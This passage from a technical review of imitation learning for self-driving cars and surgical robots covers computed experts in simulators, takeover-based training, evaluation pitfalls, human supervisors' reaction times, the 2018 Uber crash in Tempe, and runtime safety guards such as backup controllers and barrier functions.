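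| Task | Setting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle | Artificial pad | −1.7 |
| | Pig liver and gallbladder | +29.2 |
| | Chicken breast with fake blood | +14.2 |
| Cutting a clipped tube | Artificial gallbladder | +3.3 |
| | Normal pig gallbladder | +41.7 |
| | Abnormal or partly dissected gallbladder | +23.3 |

Replacing the video with the same number of extra demonstrations on the artificial pad did not help on real tissue, so the amount of data can't explain the gain from video. Policies trained only on artificial tissue often misjudged depth or approached the wrong tube, and both errors were less common with video. The last row is especially relevant because it includes organs in which the duct and the artery were in swapped positions.

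To test whether the estimated movements mattered, the researchers also trained policies on the needle videos with every movement set to zero. The gain on real tissue was then only 2.5 points, compared with 16.7 points with the estimates. This comparison probably overstates the value of the estimates, because labels of zero train the policy to hold still on real tissue, which is worse than having no labels.

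The needle videos came largely from recorded operations, but the gallbladder videos came from ImitateCholec, which doesn't contain film of human patients. The cutting results therefore don't yet show that a robot can learn this task from such film. Film of real operations could include failures that nobody would stage, such as heavy bleeding. But a program that copies every movement would also copy the mistake that caused the bleeding, so someone with surgical training would have to mark where the mistake ends and the recovery begins. Video also doesn't record how hard the surgeon pressed.

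### When lower error goes with more violations

With all four methods, researchers have to decide when the data and the policy are good enough before the policy runs where mistakes could do harm. The easiest test is to set some recordings aside and measure how closely the policy's actions match the expert's. Yee and colleagues found that this test can be misleading.

They compared 31 designs for the rabbit policy in a simulator, giving each 16 attempts of 15 seconds. An attempt counted as a violation if the policy pushed the shaft more than 10 millimetres away from the trocar, as happens when an instrument presses hard on tissue or hits the floor. An attempt counted as a full approach if the policy lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the jaws on tissue without a violation.

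One set of designs differed only in how many blocks of a large, pretrained image network could change during training. The researchers either froze every block or let up to four change.

| Blocks released | Error on recordings | Violations, of 16 | Full approaches, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

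The error on recordings falls with each row of the table, while violations rise from 1 to 11. A developer who chose the design with the lowest recorded error would have picked the most dangerous of the five. A smaller, older type of image network had an error of 0.145, also lower than the safest design's, but it had 14 violations.

Training the chosen design without correcting for the sensor delays lowered its error from 0.148 to 0.138, but it then lifted the appendix in only 3 attempts instead of 13. An uncorrected depth label describes a movement that is already partly over when the image is taken, which probably makes the movement easier to predict but less useful to carry out.

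The pattern in the table likely arises because a network with more freedom can fit details of the recorded images that don't carry over to the states it reaches by itself. The average error covers only recorded states, so it doesn't measure this problem. Low error isn't harmful in itself, but it is a poor guide to performance, and so is the number of violations alone. A policy that never moves would have no violations, and one large medical model had only two but never completed an approach. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the design that completed the most full approaches, which had a single released block.

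The result comes from one task in one simulator, and the researchers did not fit the simulator's tissue stiffness to the real organ. Chance could easily explain the difference between 1 and 3 violations, but not the one between 1 and 11. The chosen design later ran for 18 minutes on a dead rabbit without a violation. Nobody knows whether the designs that failed in simulation would have been as dangerous on a real animal, because the researchers never tested them on one.

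## Simulators and computed experts

Yee and colleagues used a simulator to choose a policy for their rabbit operations. A policy can also learn in a simulator, which usually replaces both the real world and the human expert. Errors in the simulated world are harmless, because a car that hits a cyclist there injures nobody and can start again a second later. A *computed expert* is a program that supplies the labels in place of a person, which makes them easy to obtain.

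Simulators and computed experts can be used separately. The ten people who supervised three ring-threading robots at once worked in simulation, so mistakes did no damage, but every answer took up someone's time. Bojarski and colleagues used computed labels without a simulated world, on shifted images of real roads. With both a simulator and a computed expert, DAgger can run in its original form, with a label for every state and nobody at risk. The results then depend on whether the computed expert's answers suit the learner and whether the simulation is enough like the real world.

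### How a program labels every state

Many driving studies use CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns and traffic, and take their labels from a program called PDM-Lite. CARLA keeps the exact position, size and speed of every road user, and PDM-Lite reads these numbers directly instead of interpreting images. Labelling works like this:

1. PDM-Lite searches the lane map for a route and bends it around stationary obstacles.
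2. It predicts where its own car and all the others will be over the next two seconds, assuming that the others don't change their steering, throttle or brakes.
3. If its car's path overlaps with another's, it sets the target speed to zero. Otherwise it follows the route.
4. CARLA draws what the learner's camera would show at that moment, and the training program stores the image with PDM-Lite's plan as the label.

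The learner receives the image, its own speed and some directions, and after training it drives without the program. This is often called "learning by cheating". PDM-Lite can label every state while the car is driving, and unlike a person it always gives the same state the same label.

Most of these studies report a *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. If each infraction multiplies the factor by 0.6, a car that finishes its route scores 60 with one infraction and 36 with two. Long routes therefore produce much lower scores than short ones at the same rate of error. The Bench2Drive test has 220 routes of about 150 metres, and Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. Even the expert, PDM-Lite, makes mistakes, scoring 97 on Bench2Drive and 73 on Longest6 v2.

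### Facts the learner cannot see

Suppose 100 streets with a parked van look the same to the learner's camera, but in one of them a child is standing behind the van. A careful driver slows down at every van. PDM-Lite has access to the child's position, so it passes 99 vans at 30 miles an hour and stops at the one hiding the child. Because the images look alike, a policy trained with squared error learns the average speed, 29.7 miles an hour. DAgger doesn't solve this problem, just as it doesn't solve the problem of the siren that only a human driver hears.

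*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) calls such mismatches *learner–expert asymmetry* and describes three forms. The hidden child is a case of *visibility* asymmetry. In *uncertainty* asymmetry, the expert knows other cars' speeds exactly and leaves gaps that are too small for a learner that has to estimate those speeds. In *intent* asymmetry, the expert follows a detailed route while the learner gets only one point to aim for.

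To reduce the first two, they changed PDM-Lite so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, braked for nearby visible hazards even when it predicted no collision, and, when turning across traffic, treated oncoming cars as larger than they were. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the modified expert, and afterwards changed how the network used its directions. The table shows the driving score after each step.

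| Step | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the original PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Labels from the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Last stage of path planning removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The restricted expert drove no better than the original, so the first gain of 11.5 points on the long routes came from driving that was easier to imitate.

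The later steps deal with the network's tendency to steer straight for its next route point when the car drifted off course. This tendency partly made up for covariate shift, because it brought the car back without any training on recoveries. However, the network chose its speed without regard to that point, and it sometimes steered into traffic to reach it. After the changes, most kinds of infraction became rarer, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered straight back towards the point.

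### Takeovers by a program

Labeling every state produces many labels the learner doesn't need, so in recent studies PDM-Lite takes over only when something is going wrong. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), PDM-Lite ran alongside a policy that used six cameras. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The paper calls the results "expert takeover data", although no person took over.

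Each round of training had two stages. In the first, DAgger, the policy imitated the takeovers along with all the earlier data. In the second, *preference optimization*, training made the program's action more likely than the action the policy would have chosen. The Bench2Drive driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes completed on time without an infraction rose from 25 to 41 percent. In a comparison of the two stages, DAgger alone added 1.8 points, preference optimization alone added 1.6, and both together added 4.0.

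The policy tended to stay still after stopping, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that pressed the throttle for a second if the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with nothing ahead. This rule raised the original policy's score by 5.5 points, more than half the gain from all the training on takeovers. The trained policy drove better, but its average distance from recorded driving grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres. Like the rabbit policies, it would have looked slightly worse in a test on recordings.

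The policy stopped improving after the fourth round, when it had learned from about 27,000 takeover samples. A person could label that many in about 37 hours at five seconds each. When takeovers are this selective, the program's ability to react instantly matters more than the labeling time it saves.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SimLingo, a *vision-language-action model* that describes in words what it is about to do before it plans a path. Their method, TakeVLA, also uses the second before each takeover. PDM-Lite was not driving then, so there is no action to copy. Instead, the program writes a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. A final stage uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the policy tries different actions and learns from a reward. This stage replays each takeover scene for two seconds and penalizes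 collisions and distance from PDM-Lite's path.

After three rounds of about 50,000 samples each, the driving score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7 and the success rate from 65 to 74 percent. In the first round, takeover data alone added 1.4 points, and the better wording, the warnings and reinforcement learning added about half a point each. The warnings had a clearer effect on safety margins, raising the average time to collision (how long the car would take to hit a road user ahead if neither changed speed) from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds.

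The policy did best when a fifth of the training samples came from takeovers and worst when all of them did, probably because it then lost the ability to drive normally. Gains shrank with each round, which Gao and colleagues attribute to PDM-Lite having information about traffic that SimLingo's single front camera doesn't show.

### When the program should step in

A computed expert can also be wrong in the states where the learner most needs it. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive until it crashed, then computed what PDM-Lite would have done at each moment before the crash. They ran each plan forward in a simple model of the car's motion. In the last 20 frames before a crash, 45 percent of PDM-Lite's plans still ended in a collision. PDM-Lite responds to danger mainly by braking on its planned path, and by then braking was often not enough.

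They therefore gave the program more options. If braking would not prevent the collision, it also tries paths shifted sideways, away from the other road user's direction of travel. At junctions, where stopping can be dangerous, it tries passing through at a quarter or half of the car's current speed. It keeps only plans that avoid a collision in the forward model and stay within permitted lanes. This lowered the share of failing plans from 45 to 31 percent. Most of the remaining plans failed because they started too late. The new expert had a workable plan for 95 percent of states about two seconds before the crash, but for only 58 percent in the last 0.4 seconds.

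RoG-DAgger collects its data in two sets of runs. In the first, which is possible only in a simulator, the learner is allowed to crash or break a rule. The program then labels the moments before the failure with what the car should have done, takes control and shows how to recover. In the second, the program takes over when braking is no longer enough but another plan would still work. The program considers only road users in the learner's field of view, so a moment gets no preventive label if the road user responsible for the crash was out of view at the time.

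| Method | Driving score before | After | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD | 61.8 | 71.4 | 25% | 41% |
| TakeVLA | 84.8 | 89.7 | 65% | 74% |
| RoG-DAgger | 85.1 | 90.1 | 67% | 73% |

These are Bench2Drive scores. TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger started from versions of the same model, and the difference between their scores is too small to mean much on 220 routes. RoG-DAgger's larger gains came on other tests. On Longest6 v2, its driving score was 45, while SimLingo's was 22. On a test with unfamiliar objects and situations, its success rate was 63 percent, compared with 55 percent.

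Zhong and colleagues also built their own version of TakeVLA without the reinforcement learning stage. It collected about three times as many samples as RoG-DAgger but scored lower, with 87.6 on Bench2Drive and 36 on Longest6 v2. Giving it the improved expert did not help (86.8 on Bench2Drive). They suspect that its takeovers came too early, which kept the learner out of the dangerous states where a better expert could have helped.

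To examine this, they recorded when each of four kinds of trigger would have gone off during the same drives, without letting any of them act. The drives included 276 stretches that ended in a collision and 699 that did not. The table counts the first alarm in each stretch.

| What sets off the alarm | Last 2 seconds before collision | Earlier | Never | Alarms without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
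| Steering differs from the expert's | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Learner doesn't slow down enough | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Collision predicted at constant velocity | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking not enough, another plan still works | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

Disagreement with the expert was a poor sign of danger. It set off an alarm in 618 of the 699 stretches that ended safely, no doubt often because there was more than one good way to drive. The table supports the explanation about timing but doesn't prove it, and its scoring favours a trigger designed to wait, because any alarm more than two seconds before a collision counts as too early. More direct evidence is that removing the well-timed takeovers from RoG-DAgger lowered its driving score by 3.4 points and its success rate by 7.7 points, more than removing any other part did.

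The best trigger for collecting data would not protect people well. When RoG-DAgger's alarm went off in the two seconds before a collision, it typically left only 0.72 seconds, too little for most drivers to react. It also missed 56 of the 276 collisions altogether. A safety driver on a public road should take over much earlier, which will make the corrections less informative.

The results also don't settle whether labels at the learner's own states are necessary. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a policy that only imitated recordings of a well-chosen expert reached 89.3 on Bench2Drive and 42 on Longest6 v2, close to RoG-DAgger's 90.1 and 45. With a larger and more varied set of recordings, it reached 95 on Bench2Drive. The comparison is rough, because that policy used a laser scanner as well as cameras, and a different network from RoG-DAgger's. But it suggests that at least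 some of what looks like covariate shift in these tests comes from an expert that is hard to imitate.

### Corrections without an expert at the new states

PDM-Lite works because the CARLA simulator holds every fact about its artificial towns. A recording of real traffic provides only one good answer, the path the human driver took, and it applies only where that driver was. Two recent methods, CAT-K and RoaD, let the policy drive in a simulation of the recorded scene but keep it close to the recording. CAT-K, for example, carries out whichever of the policy's most likely next movements ends nearest to the recorded path. The policy then trains on the resulting drives, in which it deviates slightly from the recorded path and returns to it.

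This breaks down when the policy strays far from the recording. If the human driver passed a junction before a lorry arrived and the learner gets there two seconds later, rejoining the recorded path could mean driving into the lorry. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a different paper called *Learning from Mistakes*, therefore rely on the recording less as the distance from it grows. Their planner receives the positions of lanes and road users instead of images, and chooses among 4,096 possible paths of four seconds each. One round goes as follows:

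1. The planner drives through the recorded scenes. A program marks the moments before a collision or a departure from the road, moments when a collision was less than a second away, and moments when the planner moved or waited at odds with the human driver.
2. At each marked moment, the program scores up to 1,024 paths for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort.
3. If no path is acceptable, the program discards the moment, because it is already too late to learn anything useful there.
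4. Otherwise the score also includes similarity to the human driver's path. This has 80 percent of the weight within about a metre of the recording, 5 percent at up to five metres and none beyond that.
5. The planner trains on the best paths, mixed with corrections from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.

On the hardest set of scenes in nuPlan, a test built from real driving logs, the planner's score rose from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100 in five rounds. The first round raised its collision score from 76 to 91 but lowered its progress score from 95 to 75. Later rounds restored most of the progress. A RoaD-style version, which always used the recording as a guide, peaked at 67.3 and then fell to 63.6. Without the replay of earlier corrections, the score reached 79.5 and then dropped to 76.2 in the last round.

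However, Gong and colleagues trained and tested the planner on the same 272 scenes. Further training on the human drivers' paths in those scenes added only 0.1 points, so the planner didn't improve by memorizing the recordings, but it may still have learned corrections that suit few other scenes. The score also rose, from 65 to 78, when the other cars reacted to the planner instead of repeating their recorded movements, though the scenes were the same. The method doesn't ask a human expert about new states, but a program does the expert's job by scoring 1,024 paths and picking the best.

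*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no human driving. It first trained a teacher by *self-play*, in which one policy controls every car in a simple simulator without images and learns by reinforcement. The early policies crash constantly, so the training data are full of near misses and recoveries. The teacher drove 2.4 billion kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, a distance that would take a single car almost 7,000 years at 25 miles an hour.

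The camera-based learner then trained on 51 hours of recorded images from real roads. For each image, the teacher received the positions of the lanes and vehicles and gave a probability for each possible action, and the learner had to match those probabilities. The learner never saw the human driver's actions. It never drove during training, so all its labels came from states that human drivers had reached.

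The learner scored 0.49 out of 1 on 88 simulated scenes, compared with 0.52 for its teacher and 0.45 for the best published alternative. Its lead over the alternative is small. When Xiong and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the learner scored 0.46 with 60 percent of the images and 0.45 with 80 percent, so random variation can change the score by at least 0.01 or 0.02. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars may try to hit the learner, it scored 0.15 and the alternative 0.26. The teacher also had no brake lights or hand signals to learn from, so the learner could not learn from it to slow down when the brake lights ahead come on. The teacher had little experience of cyclists and pedestrians, and only partial support for traffic lights.

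### Simulators made from recordings

A policy that learns from CARLA's drawn streets may fail on photographs of real ones. The test scenes for TerraTransfer came from a newer kind of simulator, HUGSim, which rebuilds real streets from camera recordings. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, blurred, coloured blobs in three dimensions. A computer can then draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied, such as half a metre further left. HUGSim can therefore produce shifted views for a whole drive, as Bojarski and colleagues did for single images. Surfaces that no camera recorded still have to be guessed, so the pictures tend to get worse as the car moves away from the original path.

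A *learned world model* is a network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's movement, without storing the street. In 2025 comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, described a driving policy trained inside such a model. During training, the world model also receives images from later in the recorded drive, so it can compute a path back to where the human driver ended up, and this path becomes the label. The world model therefore replaces both the road and the expert. Like PDM-Lite, it has information that the learner lacks, in this case about the future.

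comma.ai has used the policy in customers' cars, which makes it one of the few examples here to have left the simulator. The cars need a driver who supervises all the time, so their use on the road shows that the policy can steer acceptably under supervision. It doesn't show how often the policy would crash alone, because drivers correct many of its mistakes before anything happens.

For most of the other methods, the evidence does not include driving on real roads. Nguyen and colleagues found that training first on their CARLA data improved results on two tests made from real recordings, but the policy did not control a car in either test. Zhong and colleagues write that their dependence on CARLA limits how directly RoG-DAgger applies to real data. They also assume in their forward model that other drivers won't react for two seconds, but a real driver who sees a car swerving towards them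 is likely to brake.

### Why tissue is harder to simulate than traffic

A car is nearly rigid, so a few equations predict its path well. A gallbladder changes shape wherever an instrument touches it, and how far it stretches depends on the direction of the pull, the blood in it and what has already happened to it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), a review of 220 studies, describes a trade-off between realism and speed in simulators.

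The most realistic approach, the *finite element method*, divides tissue into small pieces and calculates the forces between them, but it is too slow for training that needs thousands of simulated operations at once. Most fast simulators use *position-based dynamics*, which moves points directly until they satisfy simple rules, such as staying a certain distance apart. This method can make a flap of tissue look right when an instrument lifts it, but it can't reproduce the mechanics of living tissue.

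Cutting is also hard to simulate because it changes which parts of the tissue are connected. The simulator must split the tissue along a line that isn't set in advance, create two new surfaces, and recalculate how everything still attached will move. If the cut opens a vessel, blood flows according to pressure, pools in the lowest place and hides the anatomy from the camera. According to Shahid and colleagues, current simulators don't routinely include bleeding or smoke, and tend to treat tissue as uniformly elastic.

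These errors get into the labels. Suppose lifting a piece of tissue safely takes 2 newtons of force, and the simulated tissue stretches 1 millimetre for every half newton. The computed expert then labels the state with a movement of 4 millimetres. If the patient's tissue is twice as stiff, the same movement pulls with 4 newtons and may tear it. A learner that copies the expert perfectly will make the same mistake, and more labels from the same simulator won't correct it.

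A common remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies uncertain properties such as stiffness, lighting or camera position between simulated runs, so that the policy is trained on a range that should include the real values. Transfer to real robots has had mixed success. In the studies that Shahid and colleagues describe, policies cut rope or suture thread in 90 to 97.5 percent of real attempts, moved a point inside soft tissue to its target in about 73 percent (nearly 100 percent in simulation), and retracted tissue in about 50 percent. In the seven studies that tested the same task in simulation and on a real robot, the success rate on the real robot ranged from 50 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. The review found no case in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning had operated autonomously on a living person.

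### From a simulated arm to a real one

Simulators model the robot more reliably than the patient. The cables that move a da Vinci robot's arms stretch, and its joints have some play, so the measured joint angles are slightly wrong. Yan and colleagues corrected for this error using a simulator, where the true angles are available. A teacher given those angles learned by reinforcement to follow a given path to within about 0.6 millimetres.

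A teacher that only follows its path perfectly cannot help a learner that has left the path, as PDM-Lite's failed plans showed. The researchers therefore trained the teacher again while disturbing its joints, so that it also learned to recover. They then ran DAgger, with the teacher labelling the states the learner reached. The learner received joint angles with random errors of up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and the image positions of five points on the instrument. Each training batch held 51,200 labelled moments, which a surgeon would need 142 hours to label at 10 seconds each.

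The learner then controlled a real da Vinci research robot without further training. It had to pick up a peg lying on its side and place it on a vertical stick, following a path that a person had recorded. The researchers also moved the whole task sideways, where the errors in the joint angles were different. For comparison, the robot replayed the recorded path without using the camera. The table gives successes in 20 attempts.

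| Sideways shift | −4 cm | −2 cm | 0 | +2 cm | +4 cm | +6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 15 | 11 |
| Replay | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's hidden knowledge did no harm here because the learner could recover it from the images. Without the five points, the learner failed in all 10 attempts. It failed in 7 of 10 when two of the points were missing, which could easily happen in an operation if blood or tissue covered the tip of the instrument. A person had to mark the points by hand at the start. The task involved only a peg and a board, so the result does not show whether the method would work for pulling or cutting tissue.

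In 2025, Long and co-authors brought simulator training closer to use in the operating room. Shahid and colleagues report that the system learned several tasks and carried out assistive ones on different laparoscopic robots. Its simulator-trained policies also assisted in surgery on a live animal. Assistive tasks such as holding tissue aside are a sensible place to start, because a surgeon can usually see a poor grip and release it before it does damage. They are also among the tasks that fast simulators imitate best, so success at them is weak evidence that a simulator could teach a robot to cut through a duct.

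The surgical equivalent of PDM-Lite would be a planner that labels states inside a virtual patient. Yan and colleagues' teacher comes fairly close, but its simulation includes a robot arm and no patient. A planner with access to a virtual patient's full anatomy could always identify the cystic duct, even under fat and scar tissue. It could place the clip without first clearing that tissue away, and a learner that copied it would learn to clip tubes it had not identified. Hiding covered structures from the planner, as Nguyen and colleagues hid pedestrians outside the camera view, would prevent this. The planner would then need a rule for deciding when enough of the anatomy was visible to clip safely, and surgeons don't always agree on that.

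## Safety supervisors that can stop the machine

A *safety supervisor* is a person or an automatic component that can stop a policy or override its commands. The supervisor's job is to prevent harm, which is separate from a labelling expert's job of teaching the policy what to do. If a test driver brakes as the car drifts towards a cyclist, the cyclist is safe, but the recording doesn't show how the car should have steered two seconds earlier. An expert who labels the recording the next day can supply that steering, but too late to prevent a collision. The two jobs are easy to confuse because an expert who takes over the controls does both at once.

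Supervising a machine requires different abilities from operating it. A human supervisor has to notice danger in time, but may be a worse driver than the policy. An automatic supervisor may need only a distance and a speed as inputs.

### Reaction time

If a supervisor takes one second to react, a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 30 metres before it starts to brake, then about 50 more before it stops, even with hard braking. In the same second, a surgical instrument tip moving at 50 millimetres a second travels 50 millimetres, and a cystic duct is a few millimetres wide. Slowing the tip to 5 millimetres a second cuts the distance to 5 millimetres, which is still enough to reach the wrong tube.

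Many drivers need more than a second to take control from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In 1,143 cases from real cars, it averaged 1.14 seconds overall, and the averages for the four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In published experiments, the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Part of the difference may be because the people in the manufacturers' cars were presumably test drivers who expected trouble.

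The experimental figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. It found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent, when they aren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when the request to take over includes a sound or vibration. Conditions with longer average response times also had more variation between drivers.

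This variation matters because a supervisor has to be fast enough every time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, one driver in 20 would need about 7 seconds or more. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 210 metres in 7 seconds.

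These times also start when the car asks for help. A learner that doesn't detect its own mistake won't ask, so the supervisor has to notice the mistake first.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project use an early system that kept a car in its lane on freeways. They had two hours of training, and knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues report in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that incautious behaviour occurred in 11 percent of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66 percent of those longer than 30 minutes. Some people fell asleep at the wheel. By the end of the programme, every participant had been clearly inattentive at some point. The finding suits Waymo, which grew out of the project and gives it as one reason for building cars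 that don't need a driver, but the company has camera recordings of the behaviour.

Professional supervisors may do better, but they can be awake and still fail to look where they should. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight bus drivers who worked as safety operators on small automated buses in Linköping, Sweden. Over two months, the operators were sleepy on only 1 percent of shifts, although 27 percent of shifts followed less than six hours of sleep. In a separate study of one shift, they wore eye-tracking glasses. At complex parts of the route, they missed 21 percent of the looks they should have made to the left, 38 percent of those to the right and 58 percent of those behind. These results come from a small sample at one site, on buses travelling at about 13 kilometres an hour.

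Watching also becomes harder as the policy improves, because people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. At Waymo's 2020 rate of roughly one disengagement every 30,000 miles, a test driver averaging 25 miles an hour would go about 1,200 hours between disengagements, more than six months of full-time work. Waymo now uses 20 countermeasures with its test operators, including checking their alertness during the drive, giving them extra tasks to keep them engaged, and adjusting their schedules.

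Surgeons who supervise a robot may face the same problem, but the existing trials are too short to show it. The policy in the rabbit operations was in control for only 66 seconds in total.

### The 2018 crash in Arizona

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat.

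| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
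| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. The system also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

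Uber had added the one-second delay because the system often detected hazards that didn't exist, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to act, but no alert sounded when the delay began. If the braking allowed to the system could no longer prevent a crash, the system was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact.

The operator had been streaming a television show and had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

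The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

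### Automatic braking under a driving policy

The test car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber had set this feature to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the braking alone prevented the collision, because it slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

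Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function to work. But a British research centre repeated the scene on a test track with a dummy and a standard car of the same model, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Uber's system was not a cloned policy, but this kind of guard can work with any policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions. Volvo's braking also had separate sensors and software, so Uber's classification errors would not have affected it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's braking on.

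### Backup controllers

A more general design pairs the policy with a simple *backup controller* and a *runtime monitor*, a program that chooses between them while the machine is running. At each step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine.
3. If the backup could still bring the machine to safety from there, the machine executes the policy's command.
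4. Otherwise the backup takes control.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour) towards a stationary lorry, and the backup brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 decisions a second, the car moves 1 metre per decision, so the policy can hold the car's speed until the lorry is 26 metres away, and the backup brakes at the next decision.

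The policy can be a network that nobody fully understands, because the safety guarantee depends only on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can check. The engineers must know in advance how the machine responds to commands, where the obstacles are and which states count as safe. A stationary car is usually safe at the side of the road but not in the fast lane of a freeway. In surgery, the right backup depends on what the instrument is doing. Holding the instrument still is reasonable in open space, but if its jaws have closed on tissue that moves with the patient's breathing, both holding still and pulling back can tear the tissue.

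Tests on imitation-trained policies give only limited evidence that safety supervisors work. SafeDAgger used a complete expert program as its backup, which isn't available on real roads. In the rabbit operations, the robot's limits never had to correct the policy's movements.

### Barrier functions

A backup controller leaves the policy alone until the last moment and then replaces it. A *barrier function* produces a smoother correction. It is a formula h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state x and negative in every unsafe one. The guard permits only commands that satisfy

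dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. h may fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall at all. If the policy's command breaks this rule, the guard substitutes the closest command that obeys it.

For the car and the lorry, let d be the distance between them, v the car's speed and b its strongest braking. A suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

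h = d − v²/(2b)

The rule then limits the car's acceleration a to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With v = 20, b = 8 and α = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to lorry | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 8 m/s², so the guard has no effect in practice |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0, so the car may not speed up |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s², or half braking |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s², or full braking |

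The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are correct. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. At 35 metres, the guard calculates that the car has 10 metres to spare, when it is actually 15 metres short of its stopping distance. A pedestrian whom the sensors miss does not appear in h. Some dangers are also hard to write as a formula, such as a police officer's hand signal or a ball that a child may be about to chase.

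In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) instead put a protective layer below the policy. They argue that relying on an interactive expert in safety-critical systems is often prohibitively expensive, if possible at all. Their adaptive controller compensates for disturbances and modelling errors, and guarantees a limit on how far these can push the machine from the behaviour the policy would produce under a known model. The design needs that model in advance. The guarantee covers only closeness to the intended behaviour, so if the policy headed for the wrong duct, the controller would help keep the machine on that course.

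### Limits on a surgical arm

Surgical robots can use similar guards. A *forbidden region* is a volume that the instrument may not enter. If h is the distance from the instrument's tip to the region's boundary, the barrier rule limits the tip's speed towards the boundary to αh. With α = 2 per second, the tip may approach at up to 20 millimetres per second when it is 10 millimetres away, and up to 2 millimetres per second when it is 1 millimetre away.

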